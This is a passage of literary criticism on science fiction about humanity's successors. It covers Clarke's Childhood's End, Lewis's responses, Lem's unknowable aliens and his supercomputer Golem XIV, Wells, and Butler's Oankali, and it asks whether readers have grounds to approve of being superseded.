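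In Stapledon's *Star Maker*, the worlds that accept destruction do so unanimously and with joy, but nobody in *Childhood's End* asks the children, who are too young to consent, or their parents. George looks at what his daughter has left behind and thinks, "She has left her toys behind but ours go hence with us." He and Jean say goodbye to each other shortly before the colony blows up its island, and the rest of the adults die out within a lifetime. Jeff's dog mourns a boy who no longer notices it. Samuelson finds the dog and the farewell cloying, but they show the loss at the scale of one household, which Stapledon almost never did. A reader who approves of the outcome has therefore at least met some of the people who suffered for it.

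### Jan Rodricks and the dissolving Earth

Jan stows away because he wants to see the stars, which the Overlords have forbidden to humans. On their home planet he sees what looks like a living volcano, a visible sign of the Overmind. When he gets back to Earth, he has aged only a few months, but some eighty years have passed there and he is the last man alive. The Overlords offer to take him with them when they leave, but he chooses to stay and describe the end to them by radio.

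For Huntington, Jan "gives us a scale by which we can measure the sacrifice". Jan is also the only human who knows the whole story, so his verdict carries unusual weight. He thinks of the road to the stars as forking, with one branch leading to the Overlords, with their science and separate selves, and the other to the Overmind. He reflects that neither takes any account of human hopes or fears. Yet in the same train of thought he decides that the Overmind has absorbed everything the human race ever achieved, and that this is fulfilment rather than tragedy.

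Jan may be right that the Overmind somehow keeps all of humanity's achievements, but the only evidence in the book is his word, and nothing he has seen supports it. The children had learned very little when they changed, and they ignore the cities, the books and the music that Jan has been playing to keep himself company.

As the children consume the substance of the planet to power their departure, the ground turns transparent beneath Jan. A great wave of emotion passes over him, and he reports it to the Overlords as a sense of achievement. He then asks whether he imagined the feeling or whether it came from outside, but he has no time to find out. The novel's last human witness reaches something very like the acceptance intuition, but he can't tell whether it is his own judgement or a side effect of the thing he is judging.

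In the last scene, Karellen watches from far out in space as the Earth disappears. He compares his people to a tribe on a dusty plain who can see the mountains but never climb them.

### What the book says about the Overmind

Clarke gives the Overlords faces, a home, a sense of humour and a grief that readers can share. Samuelson, who thinks most of the characters are puppets, calls Karellen "the most human of all" because of his sense of tragedy. The Overmind, by contrast, never speaks. Huntington admires the book but concedes that the Overmind frustrates him as a presence, since "we can know it only by its consequences".

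The novel describes the Overmind's aims in a few lines. Karellen says it is "trying to grow, to extend its powers and its awareness of the universe", but warns that this is only a theory. He believes it must by now be the sum of many races. It notices wherever intelligence appears and sends the Overlords to prepare species that are ready. He also says that humans who developed their psychic powers without supervision might have become a kind of cancer among minds and harmed others far greater than themselves, which the Overlords came partly to prevent.

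A good mind might aim at growth and awareness, but so might a mind that cares only about becoming larger. Karellen doesn't mention kindness, what the Overmind does with its knowledge, or whether the races inside it are glad to be there. The century of peace is some evidence of benevolence, since the Overmind could presumably have let most of the adults suffer and collected the children anyway. But it needed a species that had not destroyed itself first, so it had a reason to protect humanity whether or not it cared about people.

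The Overlords are poor witnesses for the Overmind. They admit that they cannot understand it, and they change their story. According to Samuelson, they first claim that they came to save humanity from itself, then that they came on the Overmind's behalf to oversee the change, and finally that they were also studying the change for their own purposes. They also faked the fleet over the capitals, which was one real ship and many projections. Clarke writes that "They would serve the Overmind because they had no choice," so their obedience does not show that they approve of it.

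The Overlords envy the species that can join the Overmind, and their envy is probably the strongest reason the novel gives for thinking that joining is good. Karellen can't join and knows little more about the Overmind than Jan does, but he is wiser than any human, so it is natural to take his wish to follow the children as a sign that they have gone somewhere worth going.

Much of the reader's trust in the Overmind therefore seems to come from trust in the Overlords. The plot encourages this. Humans feared the Overlords, who looked like devils but turned out to be considerate, so when something still stranger arrives, readers have already seen one such fear refuted. Huntington expresses the novel's structure as an equation, Humans/Overlords = Overlords/Overmind, meaning that the Overlords stand to humans as the Overmind stands to the Overlords. The proportion holds for power and understanding.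 That doesn't mean it holds for courtesy, and the disappearance of the plants and animals around the children suggests that it may not.

This complicates the inflation claim. The Overmind has hardly any human traits, yet readers such as Walton's husband are happy with an ending in which it takes everything, so approval of a successor can't depend only on how human it seems. The claim can still hold if readers accept the Overmind because the Overlords seem human. But religious feeling could also explain their approval. Samuelson points out that the Overmind closely resembles the Oversoul and other versions of God, and that the children's transformation recalls both Nirvana and the saying about becoming as little children to enter heaven. Readers who make those associations may trust the Overmind even if Karellen doesn't seem human to them. Because the novel contains both humanlike Overlords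 and religious echoes, we can't tell from it which leads readers to approve.

### Samuelson against Huntington

Samuelson's main complaint is that Clarke presents a religious fable as if it were scientific speculation. He says superior aliens may well exist but are highly unlikely to be so similar to the gods and devils of human imagination. Clarke explains psychic powers by the Overmind, which readers know about only through the Overlords, who don't understand it, so he explains one mystery with another. Worse, he explains the Overlords' resemblance to the devil by having the whole human race remember their shape from the future, because they will be present at humanity's end. Samuelson objects that this devil comes from late medieval Europe and doesn't appear in most peoples' folklore.

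Samuelson also objects on moral grounds. The book nearly forces readers to choose between the isolated reason of the Overlords and a surrender of individuality to something like God, and he thinks the surrender means giving up the responsibilities of maturity. Clarke's humans are frightened of annihilation and proud of having been chosen. Samuelson thinks this "revaluation of the inevitable as somehow 'good'" belongs to orthodox religion and fits poorly with science's usual attitude of defiance. He considers the novel an impressive failure, and he finds the middle chapters a string of flat scenes (a party, a press conference, a sightseeing trip) that never connect to the cosmic theme.

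Huntington replied the following year. He grants that the style is banal and the characters clumsy, but he thinks Samuelson has missed what holds the book together. On his account, Clarke believes progress has two stages, first rational technology and then a leap into a state so different that nothing from the first stage carries over. The leap is a gift from higher beings, and a species can only prove itself fit to receive it. Huntington prefers "transcendent" to Samuelson's "mystic" because he takes the final state to go beyond reason without opposing it. He also denies that readers face a choice, since in Clarke's scheme a species must follow reason before it can pass beyond it.

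A novel built on two stages with nothing in common is liable to split in two, as Huntington thinks *2001: A Space Odyssey* does. The Overlords prevent this in *Childhood's End*. They begin as a model of what technology can achieve and end as tragic figures who have reached its limit, so readers follow the same characters from one stage into the other. If the Overlords surpass humans, and the Overmind surpasses the Overlords, the Overmind ought to be two steps removed from humanity, yet human children become part of it. Huntington admits that this is logically inconsistent, but he says that as art it works "a kind of magical solution", because the Overmind turns out to express something that was in humanity all along.

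He notices smaller versions of the same pattern. The American moon rocket would have destroyed the atoll it was launched from. A volcano appears in the novel's first line and returns as the Overmind's visible form, and the explosion that destroys New Athens recalls it. Destruction accompanies progress so regularly that, by the end, the loss of the Earth feels like the natural way to complete a design.

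Huntington is persuasive about the novel's design, and his reading explains why the last chapters move readers who were bored by the middle. But he says outright that he is judging the artistic pattern, and that the question of whether creative progress and self-destruction really go together "does not really apply". Samuelson asks what the novel gives readers reason to believe. Both can be right, and if they are, the book's unity is a reason for caution, because a well-made pattern can make an outcome feel fitting even when the plot gives very little evidence that it is good.

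### Clarke's disclaimer and his non-fiction

The paperback of *Childhood's End* opens with a notice that the opinions expressed in the book are not those of the author. Samuelson calls this cryptic and suggests that Clarke may have realised that the choice between the Overlords' way and the Overmind's was untenable for science fiction readers. Clarke gave a simpler explanation in the foreword to a later edition. He had just published *The Exploration of Space*, a hopeful book about human expansion into the universe, and he didn't want anyone to think he had changed his mind because he had now written a novel in which the stars were closed to humanity. By the time he wrote the foreword, he had become very sceptical of the paranormal, and he said he would now aim the disclaimer at that instead.

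Clarke disowned the ban on space travel, and later the telepathy, but he defended in his non-fiction the idea that something better might replace humanity. *Profiles of the Future* grew out of essays he began in 1958 and appeared as a book in 1962, according to the Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke*. Its chapter "The Obsolescence of Man" argues that humans have invented their own successors, machines, and that evolution will continue through technology. Clarke repeated the prediction in a 1964 BBC television programme, saying that thinking machines would outstrip their makers and that he saw no reason to find this depressing. He said that modern humans had replaced the Neanderthals and presumed themselves an improvement, and that they should think it a privilege to be a stepping stone to something higher.

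People would build the machines and could presumably influence what they were like, whereas the Overmind comes from outside and answers to nobody. That difference ought to matter in weighing the two futures. Clarke's case for accepting the machines is still as thin as Karellen's account of the Overmind. He says they would know more and be able to do more, but not what they would want. The comparison with the Neanderthals doesn't fill the gap, because only the winners have judged that change an improvement. The non-fiction has no equivalent of George Greggson and the toys. Clarke was more cheerful about supersession in his own voice than in the novel, where he had to imagine people going through it.

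### Lewis's two verdicts

C. S. Lewis, the Oxford scholar and Christian writer, loved Clarke's novel but hated what he took to be Stapledon's message. In December 1938 he told a student, Roger Lancelyn Green, that Stapledon's *Last and First Men* and an essay by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had provoked him to write *Out of the Silent Planet*. Both seemed to him to have a "desperately immoral outlook" (letter in A Pilgrim in Narnia, *C.S. Lewis' 1st SciFi Fan Letters*, 2019). He gave the same outlook to his villain, Weston, a physicist who wants to take Mars for the human race whatever happens to the Martians.

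On 22 December 1953, C. S. Lewis wrote about *Childhood's End* to Joy Davidman, the American writer he later married. In the letter, which A Pilgrim in Narnia's *Love Seeds Over Literature* (2015) prints in full, he ranked the novel above anything by Stapledon. He said the chapters on the parents' loss had brought tears to his eyes, partly because of the writing but more because he had found a modern author who understood that something might have "a higher claim than the survival or happiness of humanity". He thought such a man could almost understand Christ's saying that a disciple must hate his father and mother.

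Both verdicts rest on the principle that survival is not the highest good. In his unfinished reply to Haldane, which Poe (2024) quotes in *C. S. Lewis on Science and Technology*, Lewis used "scientism" for the belief that "the supreme moral end is the perpetuation of our own species", even if the species must lose the pity, happiness and freedom that make it worth keeping. In a 1939 letter that Poe also quotes, Lewis says that thousands of people rest the whole meaning of the universe on the hope of perpetuating and improving humanity, and he calls the scientific hope of defeating death a real rival to Christianity. Someone who rejects scientism will naturally prefer *Childhood's End*, in which humans give way to something greater, to *Last and First Men*, in which they exterminate the Venerians so that their own line can go on.

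This explains a lot, but it is unfair to Stapledon, whose narrator condemns that extermination and whose wisest worlds would rather die than fight. If Lewis wanted a modern author who put something above the survival of his species, he had already read one in Stapledon.

*Star Maker* gives such a claim to the creator of the universe, and Lewis rejected it. He admired the book but thought that it "ends in sheer devil worship", as Ewing reports in *Star Maker by Olaf Stapledon*. The being stands far above humanity and the narrator bows to it, but that was evidently not enough for Lewis. Stapledon had described the being closely and put contemplation above love in its character, so Lewis could see what he was being asked to worship.

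Clarke described almost nothing about the Overmind, which is probably the most important difference. Lewis wrote that the myth almost lifts the reader out of *psyche* into *pneuma*, from soul into spirit, terms that come from the New Testament rather than from Clarke. He thought Clarke's ideas about the higher state were neither new nor profound, and wished that Clarke had philosophised less and left it a mystery. An undescribed Overmind can stand in for the God Lewis already believed in. If Clarke had written one more chapter about what it does to the races it absorbs, Lewis might have seen it as a second devil.

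Lewis's praise also credits Clarke with a conviction that Clarke hardly held in that form. Clarke belonged to the British Interplanetary Society, whose plans for space looked to Lewis like the beginnings of Weston's. The two met once, in an Oxford pub. *The Americans who married C.S. Lewis and Arthur C. Clarke* (From the Heart of Europe) quotes Clarke's recollection that neither side converted the other. As he left, Lewis told the space enthusiasts that he was sure they were wicked, "but how dull it would be if everyone was good."

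Haldane had already raised a difficulty for anyone who talks of higher claims. His 1946 attack on Lewis's novels, reprinted in his *A Scientist Strikes Back*, discusses a Martian's remark that beasts must have men to rule them, and men must have angels. Haldane observed that angels do not give most people very explicit orders, so in practice the power would go to whoever claimed to speak for them. Karellen holds this position, because humanity never hears from the Overmind and has only the word of an official who has misled them before for its claim.

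Lewis wanted to change only one thing about the book's conception. Clarke hints that the Overlords are jealous and may one day revolt, and Lewis found this motive banal. He would have made them wholly resigned, like the great pagans in Dante's Limbo, who live in desire but without hope. That ending might have been more beautiful, but it would have removed the novel's only suggestion that those who have served the Overmind longest might want to be free of it.

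## Lem's stories and criticism: aliens that cannot be understood

Clarke told his readers almost nothing about the Overmind, but he gave them Karellen, whom they could like and trust. Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), a Polish novelist and essayist who had studied medicine, wrote several books with no such character. His explorers meet something that plainly acts, sometimes on the scale of a planet, but they never learn what it wants or whether it wants anything. Readers who approve of the successors to humanity in Stapledon's or Clarke's fiction can usually name a trait they admire, but Lem gives readers very few traits to consider.

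Lem came gradually to writing aliens that cannot be understood. The Venusians in his first science fiction novel, *The Astronauts* (1951), are bloodthirsty and plan to invade Earth. Jarzębski (1977), in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, calls them a projection of human beings. The aliens in *The Magellan Nebula* (1955) also react much as people would, and a scientist in the book apologises for this. Jarzębski says that the heroes of these early books travel to the stars "with their earthly yardstick" and find that it works.

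### Lem's criticism of other writers' aliens

Lem later attacked other writers for the same fault. In a December 2002 essay, written after Steven Soderbergh filmed *Solaris*, he complained that aliens in science fiction nearly always play some game with humans, usually war, whose rules humans can eventually learn. Even an invader who wants land or water has a familiar motive, so readers who condemn him rely on anthropomorphism as much as readers who warm to Karellen.

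In earlier essays, which Barnouw (1979) summarises in *Science Fiction as a Model for Probabilistic Worlds*, Lem accused writers of taking a shortcut by inventing a planet on the far side of the galaxy and giving it earthly natural laws, which makes it another version of the remote islands in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century literature. They also fill space with human-like civilisations without asking why astronomers have heard from none. Lem thought scientists had a related blind spot because they look for civilisations like ours, and that this may be one reason for the silence. He warned that if people ever find reason elsewhere, it may differ so much from their own that they won't want to call it reason.

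Lem was kinder to Stapledon, the subject of two of his essays. In a written interview with Csicsery-Ronay, *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts* (1986), he counted Stapledon among the authors who had opened his eyes, particularly to how separate cultures could be. His harsh remarks about American science fiction so angered some members of the Science Fiction Writers of America that they had his honorary membership removed, according to Lem.pl, his official website.

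In *A Philosophy of First Contact*, the philosopher Simons classifies the usual ways novelists avoid the problem of understanding aliens. Some let the aliens speak English, as the Overlords do in *Childhood's End*. Others have humans start shooting before anyone can talk, assume that mathematics will serve as a common language, or give a character telepathy. Stapledon's travellers in *Star Maker* depend on telepathy throughout. Simons traces all of these to what Lem called "the myth of our cognitive universality", the belief that humans are ready to take in any information, however foreign its origin.

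### The ocean in *Solaris*

The planet in *Solaris* (1961) has one inhabitant, a jelly-like ocean that covers nearly all of its surface. Scientists have studied it for over a hundred years. The novel's biologists think it is primitive, like a single monstrous cell, while the physicists think it must be far more complex than any organism on Earth because it controls the planet's orbit. The ocean forms enormous structures, which the scientists measure carefully but cannot explain. When they lower instruments into it, it alters the instruments. Sometimes the readings nearly destroy the equipment and sometimes there is silence, and no reaction ever occurs twice. The research has produced a library of books, but Lem writes that the "sum total of known facts was strictly negative".

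The psychologist Kris Kelvin arrives at the research station to find one colleague dead and the others in hiding. The ocean has looked into their minds as they slept and made living copies of people connected with their worst memories. Kelvin's visitor is a copy of Harey, a woman he loved, who killed herself years before. He tries to get rid of her, then comes to accept her. She may be an experiment, a punishment or a present, and nothing the ocean does shows which she is.

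Another scientist at the station, Snaut, tells Kelvin that people only pretend to want contact with the unknown. In a translation that a Goodreads reviewer quotes, he says, "We don't need other worlds. We need mirrors." He thinks people hope to find either an idealised image of themselves in a more perfect civilisation or a picture of their own primitive past. Stapledon's galactic society is an example of the first. As Jarzębski says, the scientists wanted insight into the ocean but found only their own reflections.

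Most readers care far more about Harey than about the ocean. She loves Kelvin, is frightened when she begins to suspect what she is, and has another scientist destroy her so that no unknown power can use her to study him. If anyone on the station besides the humans is a moral patient, she is. But the ocean built her from Kelvin's memories, so the qualities that make readers love her are human ones, and readers can't learn anything about the ocean from them. Thinking better of the ocean because Harey is kind would be the same mistake as trusting the Overmind because Karellen is courteous.

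Kelvin nevertheless comes to accept the ocean after watching it alone. Jarzębski cites another critic, Maciej Szybist, who observed that Lem's characters repeatedly begin to accept an alien world once they have found it beautiful. Jarzębski suggests this happens because people who cannot grasp what a world means still have their own feelings about it, and beauty lets them experience it as a whole.

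Lem's ocean has nothing that could earn moral approval, yet its scenery alone produces a feeling of acceptance, like the one some readers have toward the Overmind. Aesthetic acceptance is no better a guide than sympathy, since something beautiful may be doing any amount of harm. Stapledon's Last Men similarly admired human history as a finished work of art, but they understood what they were admiring.

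### The signal in *His Master's Voice*

*His Master's Voice* (1968) is the memoir of a mathematician, Peter Hogarth, who joins a secret American project to decode what may be a message from space. The project is based at a huge research centre in the Southwestern desert (Vannatta, 2022, *His Master's Voice by Stanisław Lem*), and the military watches it closely. The source has been transmitting for at least a billion years. According to Centauri Dreams' *Voice of the (SF) Master*, humans notice the signal only by luck, after they have built sensitive neutrino detectors. If anyone sent it, they may have died out long before humans existed.

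The scientists use a small part of the signal to make a strange substance, but they never find out what the whole signal is for. Hogarth compares them to a savage who warms himself at a fire of burning books and thinks he has made good use of them. In another comparison, the signal is "the plan of a cathedral sent to australopithecines".

People's interpretations of the signal depend a good deal on their expectations. The generals hope it contains a weapon, which is what Hogarth and his colleague Donald Prothero fear. For a time the two scientists seem to have found one, a way to set off a nuclear explosion at a distance. They work on it in secret until they discover that its aim gets worse with range, which makes it useless. Hogarth takes this as evidence that the Senders foresaw such readers and protected the message against them. He is also impressed that the neutrino stream appears to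 favour the formation of molecules that life needs. Other scientists on the project explain the signal by natural processes, or by a cosmology in which the universe is periodically destroyed and reborn.

Hogarth is the book's severest critic of people who project themselves onto the unknown, yet he does it too. He had dreaded becoming the man who gave the generals their weapon, and when the weapon fails, he credits the Senders' foresight. But it would have failed in the same way if the Senders were indifferent or did not exist.

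He also thinks people fail to understand even one another. When they try to share someone else's feelings, he says, "we can only imagine ourselves". The method he distrusts is close to what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls empathic inference, predicting another mind by configuring one's own to imitate it. His view of people is surely too gloomy, since friends predict each other's reactions well enough to choose presents and avoid quarrels. It also weakens the case against judging aliens, because if we know our neighbours no better than we know the Senders, aliens present no special difficulty. The case is stronger if empathic inference usually works among humans, because they have similar brains and lives, and fails with minds unlike ours.

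Lem also put his complaint about science fiction into the novel. One of the scientists, short of ideas, starts reading popular stories about space. According to a review quoted by Lem.pl, he expects variety and is indignant to find monotony.

### The swarm in *The Invincible*

In *The Invincible* (1964), a space cruiser lands on the desert planet Regis III to look for a lost sister ship. The land is lifeless except for clouds of tiny metal "flies". A cloud can generate an electromagnetic field strong enough to wipe a person's memory, which leaves the crewmen it attacks as helpless as infants.

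*Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life* (Hayles, 2020) follows the reasoning of Dr Lauda, a scientist on board who works out where the flies came from. Millions of years ago a ship from another star landed on Regis III. Its crew died, but its machines survived and could build modified copies of themselves. They competed with the planet's native life and with one another. Some ran on sunlight, and since a smaller machine needs less energy, selection favoured smaller and smaller forms. A single fly can do almost nothing, but large numbers of them, following a few simple rules, overcame both the living things on land and the larger, cleverer machines. Hayles compares them to a school of fish, in which each fish responds only to the four or five nearest to it and the school as a whole escapes the predator.

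One form of life has superseded another on Regis III, and the successor may not be conscious. Nothing in the novel suggests that the swarm feels, plans or knows that it has won. If the flies are as mindless as they appear, the acceptance intuition doesn't apply to them, and a galaxy full of them would contain no one for whom anything went well or badly. This case makes Clarke's comparison with the Neanderthals look even weaker, because the flies also replaced everything but surpassed their predecessors only in their ability to survive on Regis III.

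When four men go missing and are almost certainly dead, Captain Horpach leaves it to his first officer, Rohan, to decide whether to risk another life to make sure. Hayles points out that the crew can consider this risk only because they believe that each person is irreplaceable and that they must do everything possible for anyone in danger. By contrast, no fly in the swarm is worth a rescue, because each is nearly identical to all the others. Hayles says the two sides have different values, which evolved on different planets. But the swarm may not have values at all. It behaves as if only the whole counts, but a fire also behaves that way without valuing anything, so the behaviour alone doesn't show that the swarm has values.

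Rohan does the search himself, on foot. He finds the swarm's empire beautiful as well as horrible, and decides that "not everything everywhere is for us". The humans then go home. His conclusion is a good reason to leave Regis III alone, but it doesn't follow that anyone should welcome the flies elsewhere.

### Contact by force in *Fiasco*

In *Fiasco* (1986), Lem's last novel, humans are the aliens with overwhelming power. Lem recalls on Lem.pl that when he agreed to write it for a German publisher, he knew only that "a great cosmic enterprise" would end in a spectacular failure. In the novel, the ship *Hermes* travels to the planet Quinta to make contact with its civilisation. As it approaches, every radio source on Quinta begins jamming. The ship sends many kinds of signal and gets no answer.

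The crew build elaborate theories about rival powers, arms races and levels of war. According to EBSCO, they are reading Earth's twentieth-century arms race into very little evidence, and never consider that the Quintans may want to be left alone. When politeness fails, they try displays of strength, making the planet's moon implode and projecting huge messages onto its clouds. The Quintans eventually let one man land, after the humans threaten to bomb the surface if he doesn't report back in time. He finds no inhabitants, only mounds like termite hills. By the time he realises that the mounds are the Quintans, he has missed the deadline, and his own ship destroys them.

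Lem told Csicsery-Ronay that *Fiasco* is mainly about what happens to technology when two sides distrust each other and each does everything it can to avoid being overtaken. The crew bring this distrust from Earth. They don't know what a Quintan looks like, yet they are confident enough about Quintan politics to threaten the whole planet. Condemning aliens therefore depends on projection as much as approving of them does, and in *Fiasco* the condemnation kills far more people than Hogarth's faith in the Senders could.

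Jameson (2023), in *Stanisław Lem and the Question of Aliens*, reads Lem's novels through two oppositions, one between aggression and its absence and the other between comprehension and its absence. In *Fiasco*, whether there is aggression seems to determine whether there is comprehension. The Quintans' biology and society are a mystery, but they jam every frequency and ignore every greeting, which makes it fairly clear that they want to be left alone. The crew could have respected that wish without understanding anything else about them.

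### *Golem XIV*: a successor that explains itself

Unlike the aliens in these four novels, which never give an intelligible account of themselves, the title character of *Golem XIV* (1981) talks at length. Golem is an American military supercomputer that becomes far more intelligent than its builders, loses interest in strategy, and lectures to scholars instead. Lem's *Golem XIV* takes the form of an Indiana University Press book dated 2047, with a foreword and an afterword by invented experts and two lectures, one about humanity and one about Golem. Golem then leaves the human world, a departure that Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* calls inexplicable.

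Golem tells its audience that evolution produced them by accident and that individual creatures serve only to amplify the genetic code. It considers human emotions and the moral principles from the Gospels superfluous. It recommends that humans abandon their humanity to become more intelligent. Humanity would then be superseded by transforming into something else, and Golem is the only one of these minds that openly argues for this.

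Lem had several reasons to let this successor speak. His doubts about contact concerned information from wholly foreign sources, but people built Golem and taught it their language, so it presents no problem of translation. Lem also wanted a spokesman. In a comment on the book, he says that many of Golem's opinions about the accidental creation of man are his own, delivered with more emphasis and pathos, and he compares the book to a magnifying projector. Golem is also clearest when it talks about humans, a subject its listeners know something about. It can lecture on where minds like its own might go next, but once it goes there itself, it is as silent as the ocean in *Solaris*.

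Even while Golem talks, its fluency may mislead listeners. Lem decided while writing the book that intellect can exist without personality. Golem says that simulating a particular character would restrict its mind. So listeners who feel they are getting to know Golem are probably supplying much of the personality themselves.

Lem did not want readers to take all of Golem's advice. He says that he doesn't share its view of the emotions and that he never advocated that people abandon their humanity, which he thinks nobody could seriously propose. He also meant the parting from humanity to be taken as tongue-in-cheek. He admits to being a misanthrope, though less of one than Golem.

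Csicsery-Ronay suggested to Lem that Golem's vision of rising levels of intelligence resembled the spiritual ascent that mystics describe. Lem disagreed. He said that promising people they will fly by growing wings like angels is different from promising that they will build flying machines. He put some faith in Golem's ideas because they extended real successes in computer science, and he said he believed in "a planet-mind". But he added that these ideas were only Golem's suppositions, and that what he had said about them was supposition too.

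Readers can examine Golem's arguments, unlike the Overmind's aims. When Golem argues that love is superfluous because it arose by accident, for example, they can reply that a feeling's origin does not determine its worth. But they may instead defer to Golem because it is so much cleverer than they are. In the interview, Lem said that the mental life of his fictional geniuses "was all me" and called them "half-illusions" whose genius was a matter of stage props. A reader who accepts Golem's verdict on humanity because Golem is more intelligent is therefore deferring to Lem, who rejects part of that verdict.

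### Judging a mind that nobody understands

To say that a successor's future would be good, we need some idea of what the successor would do with it and what it would be like to be that successor. Kelvin has no idea of either in the ocean's case. Near the end of *Solaris* he imagines a flawed god that cannot foresee the results of its own acts, and Snaut wonders whether the ocean might be such a god in its infancy. The evidence fits a benefactor and a tormentor equally well. If that is right, approving or condemning the ocean's future is a guess. Lem's fiction supports this conclusion better than it supports pessimism. Jarzębski, in an overview on Lem.pl, says that Lem's aliens are so different from us that we should give up all hope of mutual benefit, but that is also a prediction, and failing to understand the aliens gives us no basis for it.

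Some limits to this conclusion come from Lem's other books. In his detective novel *The Investigation* (1959), corpses move from their resting places for no reason that anyone can find. A statistician correctly predicts where and when it will happen next without knowing why it happens. If people could predict an alien as well as he predicts the corpses, they might be able to judge its future without understanding its motives. They couldn't do this with the ocean because it never repeats itself, but a real alien might be more regular.

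*Eden* (1959) raises a harder problem. Astronauts land on a planet whose hidden rulers tried to breed an improved population, failed, and decided to kill the resulting inhabitants, whom they officially call "sick persons". The crew can talk to one inhabitant through a computer, but cannot be sure how much each side understands. They discuss freeing the planet by force and decide against it because they would have to kill, and would end up killing just to cover their own retreat. The engineer protests, "By arguing like that you can justify anything." He has a point. The crew know too little to be confident that they could help, but they know enough to recognise that the rulers are killing their subjects. Someone can likewise condemn what the flies do to a crewman's memory without any view about the flies' inner life.

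People who withhold judgement about an alien successor need not be neutral about being replaced by it. They know a good deal about what is worth keeping in human life. If they know nothing about what would follow, they have a reason to refuse the exchange, unless they think human life is bad on the whole. Lem's scepticism therefore supports resisting a takeover, though it gives no grounds for thinking the newcomers evil.

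Simons thinks that Lem carries his scepticism too far, into the fatalistic view that contact must fail. He cites the history of electromagnetism. When Hans Christian Ørsted announced that an electric current affects a magnetic needle, scientists lacked the concepts even to state such results in general terms, and Faraday and Ampère developed those concepts through long exploratory work. People may therefore come to understand a phenomenon that has baffled everyone for a century once they ask better questions. Barnouw similarly reads Lem's aliens as "radically, though not incomprehensibly, alien". The correction is fair, and it makes the withheld judgement provisional. But physicists like Faraday and Ampère have only had to find out how things behave, while someone deciding whether to welcome a successor also has to know what it cares about.

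### The objection that Lem designed his aliens to be unintelligible

Lem's aliens are as artificial as Clarke's. The scientists on Solaris never get the same reaction twice because Lem wrote it that way. A novelist can make every experiment fail as freely as he can give his aliens a taste for music. If the taste for music tells us nothing about real aliens, it is hard to see why the failed experiments should.

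Lem's accounts of how he wrote do little to answer this. In 2002 he said that he had wanted to cut every thread that might lead readers to personify the ocean, which sounds as if he planned it. But in 1986 he denied having set out to write about a futile attempt at contact, and said that he hadn't even known at first that there would be an ocean. Elsewhere he recalls that when he wrote the scene in which Kelvin arrives at the station and finds Snaut drunk and terrified, he didn't know what Snaut was afraid of. Working without a plan doesn't make the ocean a discovery, though, because Lem threw away whatever didn't please him.

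Lem told Csicsery-Ronay that he kept ideas he thought unrealisable, such as time travel and telepathy, for his comic stories, and that *Solaris*, *The Invincible* and *Fiasco* contain no such ideas. This shows what he believed to be possible, but it is little evidence of what is likely. Jarzębski says that Lem was building models to test ideas and did not claim to picture the real future.

The objection is therefore right that Lem's novels are no better evidence than anyone else's of what real aliens are probably like. They can still give readers a reason to withhold judgement about supersession, because that requires only a serious possibility that real successors won't resemble Clarke's Karellen, and a single coherent example goes some way towards showing this. Clarke's novels can't justify approval in the same way, because approval based on Karellen depends on real successors resembling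 him.

Lem's aliens are not equally coherent. Kracher rejected C. S. Lewis's Martians because natural selection could not have produced them, and the ocean has the same problem. It is the only creature on its planet, so selection has no population to work on, and Lem never settles where it came from. The Senders in *His Master's Voice* cannot be judged this way because readers learn nothing about them. The flies meet the standard best because Lem gives them ancestors, rivals and a reason to shrink, although Hayles notes that he barely explains how the first machines copied themselves. Lem's characters also come closest to understanding the flies. Lauda can explain where they came from and why they won, but he finds no mind in them to understand.

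## Later stories compared: how human the successors are and what readers are asked to accept

Later writers separated traits that Stapledon and Clarke usually gave to the same aliens. In Lem's *The Invincible*, a swarm of tiny machines takes over a planet without, as far as anyone can tell, having a mind. Octavia Butler's aliens care about people but override their refusals. Peter Watts's are highly intelligent but not conscious. Eliezer Yudkowsky's have strong moral feelings, which lead them to do things that horrify his human characters. Comparing these stories gives a rough idea of which traits readers respond to, and whether they respond mainly to how human the aliens seem.

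### Wells's Martians and a monster with eggs

H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) is the classic story of hostile aliens. Its Martians, "intellects vast and cool and unsympathetic," envy humans their planet and easily defeat human armies before Earth's bacteria kill them. According to Endersby (2022), in *Aliens in Science Fiction*, Wells put all humanity on the losing side of the usual story of empire, in which an advanced people conquers a backward one. Wells reminds his readers of the bison and the dodo, and of the Tasmanians, whom he says European settlers exterminated within fifty years. He asks whether people with this record can complain if Martians behave the same way.

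Hardly anyone finishes the book wanting the Martians to win, even though they resemble people in coveting land and taking it, as the settlers did. If every kind of human-likeness raised approval, readers should like them. So the inflation claim has to be about traits people like in themselves, such as love and curiosity. Wells asks his readers to admit that they have no right to feel wronged, which they could do without approving of the Martians and while still fighting them.

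Endersby also describes "The Devil in the Dark", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek* in which a monster is killing miners on a distant planet. Mr Spock reads its mind and learns that the round stones the miners have been smashing are its eggs. Gene Roddenberry, who created the series, said that once viewers understood the creature, "it wasn't just a monster – it was someone". Its body and its killings haven't changed, but viewers see it differently because they learn that it has a motive any parent would share. But the episode asks viewers only to accept the creature living alongside the miners, which is much less than accepting it as humanity's replacement.

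### The Oankali in *Lilith's Brood*

Octavia Butler's trilogy *Lilith's Brood* consists of *Dawn* (1987), *Adulthood Rites* (1988) and *Imago* (1989). A nuclear war has killed most of humanity, and the Oankali, tentacled aliens with an inborn drive to exchange genes with other species, have collected the survivors. Lilith Iyapo wakes on their ship, where she is both a patient and a prisoner. The Oankali promise to return people to a restored Earth. In exchange, as McCombs and Webster explain in an appreciation of *Dawn*, the new Earth will belong to hybrids of the two species, and unmixed humanity will end.

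The Oankali have a third sex, the ooloi, who combine the parents' genes. Humans who join an ooloi's family can no longer bear to touch a human partner except through it. Those who refuse may live in their own villages, but the Oankali have made them sterile. At the end of *Dawn*, Lilith's ooloi makes her pregnant without asking, and tells her that she wanted a child but could never have said so. The Oankali justify all this by claiming that humans are both intelligent and hierarchical, and that this combination will always destroy them. They later let the resisters found a colony on Mars and have children there, although they expect the colony to fail.

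The Oankali are also patient and affectionate, and they hate killing. Both their kindness and their coercion come from sensing what a human body wants and trusting that over what the person says. Critics weigh the two differently. Czerniakowski (2025), in *Posthuman appreciation of life in Octavia Butler's Lilith's Brood*, discusses enslavement and rape in the trilogy but still concludes that the Oankali are ultimately benevolent saviours.

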